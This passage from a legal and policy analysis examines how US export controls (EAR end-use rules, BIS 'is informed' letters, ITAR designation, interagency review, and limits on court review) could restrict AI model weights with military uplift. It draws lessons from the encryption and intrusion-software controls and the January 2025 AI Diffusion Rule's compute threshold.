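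Section 744.21 fits the seeker better. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end use to include anything that contributes to the development or production of items on the Munitions List. A Chinese missile laboratory using the model to design a seeker would be a clear example. For Russia and Belarus, the provision covers every item subject to the EAR, but for China it covers only the items listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, which identifies them by their entries on the Commerce Control List. The weights in the hypothetical have no such entry, so the developer would not need a license under this rule even if it knew exactly what the laboratory planned.

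Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR, for China as well as Russia, but applies to fewer recipients. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. Its examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A missile laboratory does not normally qualify. The use must also support such an organization, so designing a seeker for an artillery regiment would not count.

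In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed revising both provisions and adding a category of "military-support end users". The separate list of items for section 744.21 was still in place in August 2026, so the gap in the China rule remained.

Section 744.6 restricts people and companies instead of items. It forbids US persons to support certain activities without a license, including military-intelligence end uses and work on weapons of mass destruction. A 2021 rule, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, made clear that this applies even if the item involved is not subject to the EAR. "Support" includes performing a service that the US person knows may assist the restricted end use, so an American company that knowingly ran a model for the GRU could need a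 license even if it never exported the weights. The seeker laboratory would again fall outside the military-intelligence provision, but it could come under the missile provisions if the munition had a long enough range.

BIS applied these controls to AI training in a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement covered advanced chips used to train models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS warned that an exporter might need a license to supply the chips if it knew the model was for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. A company abroad that already had the chips might also need a license to begin using them for such training, as might US persons who helped with it.

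The guidance applies based on the purpose of the training, before there is a finished model to test. It could stop an American cloud company from knowingly helping a Chinese intelligence service train a model. It would not restrict the developer in the hypothetical, because that developer trained its own model for ordinary customers and because a seeker for a conventional munition is neither military intelligence nor a weapon of mass destruction. The guidance also only told companies how BIS thought existing license requirements applied, and created no new ones.

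### "Is informed" letters

BIS can get around many of these limits by informing a company that a particular export needs a license. Under section 744.21(b), it can do so for "any item", even one that isn't on the separate list, if it sees too great a risk that the item will end up in military use in one of seven countries, including China and Russia. Section 744.22(b) gives BIS a similar power for military intelligence.

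The fastest route is a letter from BIS telling a company that it needs a license. Under section 744.21, BIS can give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The provision requires a judgment about risk but no particular evidence, and it sets no end date for the license requirement. If the company applies for a license to export to China, BIS starts from a presumption of denial. HSF Kramer reports that BIS is using such letters more often, including one to the chip company Nvidia in 2025 about exports of certain products to China.

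In the seeker case, BIS could write to the developer that it needs a license to send the weights to Singapore because the file might end up in the Chinese laboratory. BIS would not have to define a class of dangerous models or wait for other countries to agree. But the letter would bind only that developer. If another company already had a copy of the weights, BIS would need to write to it too, and the letter would not restrict a competitor with an equally capable model.

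The reason for the letter also limits what it can reasonably cover. A risk of diversion to China could justify controlling exports to a data center in Singapore with Chinese customers. That risk much less clearly justifies a license requirement for every country and every foreign person, like the one in the letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown calls that use of the military-intelligence provision unprecedented.

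### Designation under the ITAR

The State Department, with the agreement of the Defense Department, decides what goes on the US Munitions List. Under the ITAR, it can add an item that provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage" warranting control. "Critical" is a higher standard than "significant", and as with the other routes, no rule requires a particular test to show that an item meets it. Amending the list can take months or years. State can act faster by placing an unlisted article in Category XXI, a holding category, until it amends the proper part of the list.

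Export controls already cover the seeker itself. An older edition of *The United States Munitions List* in the Code of Federal Regulations named homing seekers and guidance systems for projectiles, and the list still includes seekers for guided missiles. The ITAR also covers technical data for designing one. If the model produced a detailed design and an engineer emailed it to China, the State Department could treat that as an unlicensed export of technical data without designating the model.

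Designating the model would be far more drastic. The ITAR require licenses for most exports to most countries, apply to foreign employees in the United States, and continue to cover an item after it leaves the country. State's policy is to deny licenses for China. These rules make sense for a model that a defense contractor trained to design seekers. But a general-purpose model might also help millions of people write emails and computer programs, and the ITAR would apply to the whole file. State once kept ordinary encryption software on the Munitions List, so civilian use doesn't make designation impossible, but officials would need to be very worried about the model's help with seekers to restrict its civilian uses too.

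### Comparing the routes

| | New list entry | 0Y521 entry | Section 4817 | End-use controls | ITAR designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | BIS | Commerce, with Defense and State agreeing | President-led process, then Commerce | BIS by letter; exporters apply the published rules themselves | State, with Defense agreeing |
| Legal test | ECRA's general policy | Significant advantage to the United States, or foreign policy reasons | Essential to national security | Exporter's knowledge, or unacceptable risk in BIS's view | Critical military or intelligence advantage |
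| Evidence required | None specified | None specified | Public and classified information, but no specific test | Facts about the use or user; no test of the item | None specified |
| Time | Weeks to over a year | Weeks | Months; perhaps days for an interim control | Days or less for a letter | Months or years; less in Category XXI |
| Who must comply | Everyone holding the item | Everyone holding the item | Everyone, or one company under an interim control | Exporters and US persons; one company for a letter | Everyone holding the item |
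| When it lapses | When BIS removes it | After one year, or three with extensions; later only if the Under Secretary acts | No fixed date | No fixed date | When State removes it |

Officials in a hurry would probably send a letter first and prepare a 0Y521 entry while the letter was in force. The letter would stop the Singapore export, and the entry would then cover other holders of the weights and make public what BIS had restricted. Neither document would have to mention CAISI's test.

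### How the departments vote

Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, lets State, Defense and Energy review license applications submitted to Commerce, and section 4817 applies the same procedure to emerging technologies. The three departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, a Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days.

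If the developer applied to send its weights to Singapore, Defense could use CAISI's finding to argue for denial. But Defense could lose the vote if the other departments thought the data center was secure or the commercial cost of denial was too high. Under section 4817, Commerce must also consider any information from the Director of National Intelligence about the threat the export poses.

Another interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which foreign companies go on BIS's lists of restricted recipients. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury take part. It adds a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. The committee could add the Chinese laboratory to the Entity List, which can require a license for any item subject to the EAR, including weights that are not on the Commerce Control List. This would be a good response to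 a direct sale to the laboratory, but it would do much less about a company not on the Entity List that obtained the weights and passed them on.

Neither section 744.21 nor section 744.22 requires a vote before BIS sends a letter to an individual company, but Defense and State can each block a 0Y521 entry by refusing to agree. A Commerce official convinced by the finding can therefore impose a private restriction more easily than a public one.

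### Limits on court review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to give notice of a new rule and consider comments, and it lets courts strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Act, including the entire chapter on judicial review, except in certain penalty proceedings. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, took the view that a similar exemption in an earlier export statute made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

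This matters for findings of uplift because they are easy to dispute. The seeker developer might believe that CAISI compared its model with an unrealistically weak baseline, or that the four engineers were unusually good. The developer could tell BIS, but it could not ask a court to set aside the license requirement under the ordinary standard for poorly reasoned agency decisions. An outside expert who thought the control was too weak would have the same problem.

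Despite the exemption, a company can still try to argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. According to Mayer Brown, an Anthropic customer has made the second argument against the June 2026 letter. A court hearing such a case would decide whether Commerce had the power to act, and could do so without deciding how dangerous the model was.

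ITAR decisions are at least as well protected from legal challenge. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles. *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, an ATF regulation on arms imports, notes that the Act also exempts the control of these items from the usual rulemaking procedures.

### Whether BIS has to act

None of these provisions requires BIS to respond to a finding of military uplift. Section 4817 comes closest because it uses the word "shall", but the duty it creates begins only after the government has identified a technology as essential to national security. Officials have no deadline for considering a particular model, and they could read CAISI's report on the seeker and do nothing. Commerce must report to Congress at least every 180 days on the results of its actions under the section, which gives members a chance to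 ask why it has not acted.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. Lawsuits to make a federal agency do something it has unlawfully failed to do normally rely on the same chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act that ECRA excludes. Even if the government formally identified seeker-designing models as an emerging technology and Commerce then ignored them, an outside group would probably struggle to get a court order compelling it to act.

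In May 2024, Representative Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with members of both parties. The bill would have given BIS explicit authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and over related work by US persons. That authority would have removed much of the doubt about whether a model counts as a "technology" under ECRA. The committee approved the bill by a large majority later that month, but the House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

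## Earlier controls on software: encryption and intrusion tools

Long before anyone proposed controlling model weights, the United States tried to keep encryption software and tools for breaking into computers away from foreign armed forces and intelligence services. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, was on the Munitions List until 1996 and tightly controlled until 2000. Intrusion tools have been on an international control list since 2013, but BIS did not write a working US rule for them until 2021.

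### Encryption as a munition

Good encryption prevents the United States from reading a foreign army's orders, though it doesn't improve the army's firepower. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a Justice Department brief in a lawsuit over the controls, explains that the NSA intercepts foreign communications and that cryptography can seriously damage this work. As with AI models, the uplift depended on the baseline. An American encryption program would greatly help an army that used weak ciphers, but might not help one that already had skilled cryptographers.

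The Munitions List described cryptographic software by its function, so the description fitted a bank's software as well as an army's. As quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the list covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

Officials made the control more workable by basing it on key length. A key is a string of binary digits, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try every possible key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

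| Date | Longest key for widespread export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software, after a quick review |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | The company commits to adding key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | One technical review |
| January 2000 | No limit for most products | Technical review, and reports after export |

Key recovery, or key escrow, let someone other than the user supply the key to the authorities. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996), as BIS was then called, described an early version in which the State Department could transfer control of escrowed products to the Commerce Department one at a time. The products would still need an export license for every country except Canada.

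Key length was a much better parameter for export controls than most of those available for AI models, because any exporter could count the bits in a key. But limits based on key length became outdated. In January 1997, a Berkeley graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 of the university's computers. The following year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then, students could also break encryption weak enough for the NSA to read, which gave foreign customers a good reason to buy from other suppliers.

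### The 1996 transfer to Commerce

In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of most encryption products from the State Department to the Commerce Department, citing the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the US economy (Clinton, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). The State Department kept control of those specifically designed or modified for military applications (U.S. Department of State, *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations*, 1996).

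The transfer had limited effect because Commerce applied special rules to encryption. Unlike other software, encryption software stayed under the EAR even after someone published it. Posting it on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Commerce could normally remove a national security control if foreign companies sold a comparable product, but Clinton's order ruled this out for encryption. The White House (1996) let the Secretary of Commerce consider foreign products in licensing decisions but did not require him to act on what he found.

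The order also said that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it might convey. Its drafters probably had the courts in mind, since the government was already defending three lawsuits challenging the controls on free speech grounds.

### The government's case

The U.S. government argued that it had not banned exports, because licensing let officials find out where a product was going and why, and approve harmless sales. It also argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a working tool even when a professor publishes it, because anyone can convert it into a running program in seconds.

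The US government argued that exporting encryption could do harm even if comparable products existed abroad. This was plausible because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies made much of the world's software. The argument looks weaker for an army, which needs only one good program. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in American software by several years, and the NSA could read more in the meantime. The public record doesn't show how much intelligence this saved. The evidence in court consisted largely of statements by NSA and State Department officials about the general danger.

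### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

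Karn sued and lost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered the source code. It found that the government had restricted the diskette because it could be used to hide messages, not because of the ideas in the code. A restriction of that kind is valid if it is within the government's power, furthers an important interest and is no broader than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. The judge treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to weigh the actual harm to national security.

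The judge in *Karn* relied partly on an earlier ruling that courts cannot review whether an export would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of other countries". ECRA now uses nearly the same words. A judge who followed *Karn* would therefore not review a finding of military uplift, however good or bad the test behind it.

The transfer to Commerce came while Karn's appeal was pending. Commerce's controls rested on an emergency-powers law that, unlike the arms export statute, did not expressly bar judicial review. The appeals court did not rule on the constitutional questions and sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether it could now review the decision under ordinary administrative law. (Congress has since exempted BIS's work under ECRA from such review.) Karn let the case end as moot after the January 2000 rules freed his code, and wrote in *The Applied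 Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had got practically everything he wanted.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method that he called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a license for the source code, for instructions in plain English and, at first, even for his academic paper. Snuffle was partly a comment on the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions (functions that turn a file into a short fingerprint). Bernstein showed how to build encryption around a hash function in less than four printed pages of code.

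In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A license requirement for publishing it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that a speaker needs official permission in advance. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the majority found several missing:

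- Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited their discretion.
- An application had no deadline once it reached the President.
- An applicant who lost could not go to court.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they took no position on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people want to use it rather than discuss it. The majority also noted that the government had not claimed that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that can justify a prior restraint in rare cases. Officials with a specific and well-tested finding of uplift might at least be able to make that claim.

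The ruling lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to let a larger panel rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein continued to challenge the new rules. In October 2002, the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of them, according to a Bernstein press release that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that Bernstein lost in July 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown a sufficient injury. Bernstein's site, cr.yp.to, gives the ground as ripeness, meaning the dispute was premature. On both accounts, the court never decided whether the revised rules were constitutional.

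Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh that protection, and that a court should consider what the code does when it weighs the government's interest. But the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them.

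A finding of uplift would matter much more under this approach than under *Karn*. The government could use it to show that the harm was real, and the exporter could reply that the control would achieve nothing because foreigners already had something equally good. No court applied the test to encryption. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back for a decision under the new rules, and he settled. He did not want to risk the victory he already had, according to his statement reposted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*.

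*Junger* is thus the only one of these appellate rulings on speech that still stands, and it binds federal courts in only four states. No appellate ruling against the encryption controls survives. A legal blog post, also titled *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), says this is because the government relaxed its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, while promising not to prosecute some of the people they still covered. The cases concerned code that programmers read, and it is unsettled whether their reasoning protects publishing weights.

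### Why the encryption controls gave way

The lawsuits probably explain why the government freed published source code in January 2000, but not why the same rules let companies sell finished products with strong encryption, which Karn, Bernstein and Junger had not sued over. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, the new policy relied on a technical review before sale, simpler reporting after export, and a process for reviewing exports of strong encryption to foreign governments.

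Commercial pressure was probably more important for these products. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A foreign competitor without such limits could sell the stronger version to everyone. In 2015, long after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the weaker "export-grade" keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

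The controls also failed to keep the knowledge in the country. *The Applied Cryptography Case* notes that the code on Karn's diskette had been on foreign websites for years while the diskette still needed a license. Because printed code was exempt, supporters of the email encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as books in 1997, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption code from published descriptions.

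Encryption is still subject to export controls. It has its own entry, 5D002, and the State Department controls military encryption. The U.S. Department of Commerce has justified the remaining controls on the ground that encryption can conceal hostile or criminal activity. Companies can now send most commercial encryption products to most countries under a license exception or as mass-market goods, sometimes after a review. They still need licenses for embargoed countries and for some sales of specialized products to foreign governments.

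### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The controls on intrusion tools began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which a group of states set up in 1996 to coordinate their exports of arms and dual-use goods. China is not a member. A member proposes a change to the common control lists, national experts discuss it, and the members vote at a plenary meeting, usually in December. Changes require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block one.

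The lists have no legal force in a country until its government writes them into national law. Each government also decides for itself whether to grant a license, so an exporter can get permission in one country for a sale that another would refuse. National law can lag behind the lists by a year or more, as it did in the United States after the 2021 plenary.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls aimed at the kind of commercial spyware that companies such as Italy's Hacking Team were selling to governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

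The entries covered the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop did not need a license.

BIS proposed a US version in May 2015. It would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would have presumptively denied licenses for items that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to attack flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Security researchers objected that this would stop them from fixing the flaws.

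Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To prove that the flaw is dangerous, she writes a short program that gets past the router's protections and makes it run a command of her choice. Her program is intrusion software under the definition. She could probably send it without a license, but her explanation of how to build one like it is technology for developing intrusion software. Under the proposal, she would need a license to email that explanation to the manufacturer, which is the safest way to report the flaw, or to discuss it with an Indian colleague at the next desk. She would not need a license to publish it where any hacker could read it, which is the most dangerous way, because published technology is outside the EAR.

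Google warned in July 2015 that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. BIS never finalized the proposal. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text, and in December 2017 they agreed on narrower wording. The software entry now focused on tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The technology entries no longer covered the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyberattack, or "vulnerability disclosure", which includes reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it.

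In October 2021, BIS published a rule based on the new text. The rule took effect in March 2022 and included a license exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers most countries and customers but excludes many foreign governments. An exporter also can't use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

| Example | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
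|---|---|---|
| The researcher explains the flaw to the German manufacturer | License required | No license required |
| A US firm sends a German bank a controlled tool for testing the bank's own network | License required | ACE applies |
| A US firm sells the same tool to a Chinese police agency | License required | License required |

The US rule came almost eight years after the Wassenaar entry. BIS could move much faster against a named company. Two weeks after publishing the rule, it put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List, which restricted American exports to NSO without requiring a definition of spyware.

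### What carries over to model weights

Weights should be much easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer could write a good cipher at home, while training a leading AI model takes a lot of money and many advanced chips. Few companies can do it, and the American ones mostly don't publish their best weights. BIS could reach most of the relevant holders with a few letters. It would also be impractical to export the weights as a printed book for volunteers to scan, as people did with encryption code.

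Developers of closed-weight models also have less reason to fight a control on weights than software companies had to fight controls on encryption. Foreign customers needed their own copies of an encryption program, but they can use a closed-weight model without receiving the weights, so the developer loses fewer sales. However, a foreign military may also need only access to the model, which a control on weights does not block.

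Foreign availability could undermine a control on weights in the same way, if a comparable open-weight model is already online. The government's argument for slowing the spread of strong encryption would be less convincing for weights. Slowing encryption was useful because many intelligence targets used whatever came with their software, but a military laboratory that wants a model to write drone software is more likely to search for the best one it can get.

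An entry for models "capable of" finding software flaws could repeat the problem with the 2015 proposal, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. BIS could write an exception for defensive work, as it did with ACE, but it would be harder to enforce for weights. The researcher's explanation concerns one flaw in one router, and it loses most of its value to attackers once the manufacturer fixes the flaw and customers update their routers. A foreign company that receives weights for defensive testing can use them for anything, for as long as it keeps the file. An exception for weights would therefore have to depend mainly on who the recipient is and how well it protects the weights.

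Wassenaar is also too slow to deal with a particular model. Its members took four years to agree on usable wording for intrusion software, and in that time developers would replace a model several times. The United States could act alone in the meantime, but that would raise the other complaint from 2015, that security teams include people of many nationalities who need to share technical details every day. AI developers also employ many foreign researchers and would object for the same reason.

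## The January 2025 control on closed model weights and its withdrawal

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the first US export control on AI model weights, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. The control was a small part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with how many advanced chips companies could send to each country.

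BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 15, 2026 to meet its strictest security standards. Exporters could use the new license exceptions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

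An outsider can roughly estimate the training operations for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the weights file. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a closed model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so the weights fall just outside the entry. With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, and the developer needs a license to export the weights. The threshold for a model of this size is about 41.7 trillion tokens, and there is no reason to think that a model suddenly becomes more useful to an army at that point.

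No existing model met the threshold in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of the threshold. BIS was writing for future models, expecting the largest developers to keep increasing their computing power severalfold each year.

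The January 2025 control did not apply to published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The essay argues that exemptions like this one made the control largely symbolic.

The entry also left out some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

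This was the closest the rule came to the baseline in a finding of military uplift. But the rule compared the two models by training operations, which can give the wrong result. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and performs as well as an American closed model that took 2 × 10^26. Matching the Chinese model requires at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so the rule, read literally, would still control the American weights even though an equally good model is free online.

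BIS also measured how capable a model was by its aggregate score on widely used benchmarks. Two models can have the same average score and still perform very differently on a particular military task, as Anthropic's drone tests later showed for models from the same company.

### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a license to send controlled weights to any country, including close allies. It gave two main reasons. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy restricted chips, and a thief could copy stolen weights and immediately send them anywhere.

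Many exports would not have needed a license, because BIS also created License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). For weights, the exception depended mainly on whether the recipient had its headquarters in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive weights almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. The data center holding the weights had to meet BIS's security standards.

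For end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company anywhere else, BIS would review license applications under a presumption of denial. The table shows how these rules would have applied to a developer in California with a closed model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Stores the weights in an American cloud company's data center in Singapore | No license, if the site meets the security standards |
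| Gives a copy to a German company in Germany | No license, if the site meets the security standards |
| Gives a copy to a Singaporean company in Singapore | License required; presumption of denial |
| Gives a copy to the German subsidiary of a Brazilian company | License required; presumption of denial |
| Gives a copy to a Chinese company in any country | License required; presumption of denial |
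| Lets a Chinese company use the model through an API | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights | No license |

This control would have helped officials worried about the seeker-designing model prevent a direct sale of the weights. But it would not have stopped the developer from copying them to a data center in Singapore owned by an American company. The missile laboratory could also have kept using the model through an API. BIS presented API access as an advantage, since foreign customers could use even the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

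The certification and reporting duties in License Exception AIA applied to chips, so the protection for weights came mostly from the security standards. A data center had to meet the US government's requirements for highly sensitive unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to check it every year. It had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country was allowed unescorted access.

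The standards also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If someone could extract the whole file through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow API and secure it against theft. At two bytes per parameter, the file for the 400-billion-parameter model would be 800 gigabytes, so any interface that could send more than about 51 kilobytes per second would need these protections. That is roughly 13,000 tokens of text per second, which a popular service could easily exceed.

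These standards were probably the part of the control most useful against a foreign military. An intelligence service that wanted a closed American model's weights would be unlikely to apply for a license, and would have to steal them or recruit someone with access.

BIS mostly avoided the problem of foreign staff that had caused much trouble for its 2015 proposal on intrusion software. The license requirement did not cover deemed exports to the permanent, regular employees of companies based in the favored countries. An Indian or Chinese engineer with a permanent job at the California developer could therefore study the weights without a license. The exemption might not have helped a visiting researcher or a short-term contractor. Because of the exemption, the license requirement also did little to stop an employee from later taking what they knew, or the file itself, to a foreign government.

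### Models trained abroad or on rented chips

Developers could have tried to avoid the control by training their models outside the United States. BIS anticipated this with a foreign direct product rule for weights, which extended the control to weights trained in foreign data centers on controlled chips.

For example, if a French company trained a large closed model in Norway on Nvidia chips, it would need a US license to give the weights to a Brazilian company. BIS would presumptively deny that license, even though the weights had never been in the United States and no American had worked on the model.

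Under a note to this rule, a foreign-made model that met the terms of 4E091 remained controlled even if someone fine-tuned it or quantized it (stored its parameters with less precision to make the file smaller).

BIS set a separate limit on fine-tuning for "validated end users", companies it had approved in advance to run data centers with large numbers of chips. They could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the favored countries, or for a company based outside them, without permission. They could fine-tune one using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, more than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A validated data center could therefore have adapted a controlled model quite heavily, although BIS separately barred it from supporting the armed forces and intelligence services of embargoed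 countries.

BIS also wanted cloud companies to watch for foreign customers who rented American chips to train their own models, so it added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should look into before going ahead with a transaction. Red flag 28 applied when a cloud company helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer from outside the favored countries. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked aiding a violation.

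Under the control, an Indian company that rented chips in Ohio and trained a model above the threshold would have needed a license to export the weights to India, and BIS would probably have refused it. The company could have left the weights in Ohio and used them over the network. It could also have published them, because published weights fell outside 4E091 and BIS stated that none of its conditions for validated data centers applied to intentional publication.

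The Indian company could not send the file privately to its own office, but it could post it publicly, where any foreign army could download it. Security researchers complained about the same odd result in 2015. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, warned that the rule might encourage companies to move to open models as an "escape hatch". Most commercial developers would not give away an expensive model just to avoid a license application, but a government-backed project that wanted independence from Washington might.

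### Computing power in place of a military test

BIS had military reasons for controlling weights. It cited the US intelligence community's assessment that AI could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and support powerful cyberattacks. It also relied on its earlier findings that foreign armed forces wanted advanced chips for military planning, logistics, and autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence.

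These were judgments about AI in general, and mostly about what future models might do. BIS could not have tested the models it was controlling, because none of them existed yet. Once a developer had trained one, the license requirement would apply without anyone having to show that the model could design a seeker or guide a drone, or that it would help a foreign army more than the tools the army already had.

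The case for using computing power anyway was fairly strong. BIS argued that much of the progress in AI had come from training larger models on more data. Developers could also calculate the number of operations in advance, so they would know whether they needed a license before spending money on training. BIS pointed out that ECRA calls for transparent and predictable rules, and a classified test of military usefulness would be neither.

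BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread. This seems like the best argument for the threshold, because testing takes months and a finding of uplift is of little use if the weights have already left the country. A control based on computing power would keep the weights in the country during testing.

However, the rule did not specify what should happen after the tests. A model found to be harmless stayed under control until open-weight models matched it, and License Exception AIA still applied to a model found to be dangerous. A finding could have affected only license applications, for which BIS said it would consider the model's performance.

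BIS (2025) received 67 comments on the rule. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, posted his in the Hacker News thread *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* under the username chriskanan, and called the 10^26 threshold "misguided".

There are several good reasons to doubt it. Developers keep improving their methods, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it tried. By the formula above, V3 used less than a tenth as many training operations. A threshold that is right for one year's methods will therefore miss some equally capable models a year or two later. The provision for open-weight models makes this problem worse, because it could only raise the threshold.

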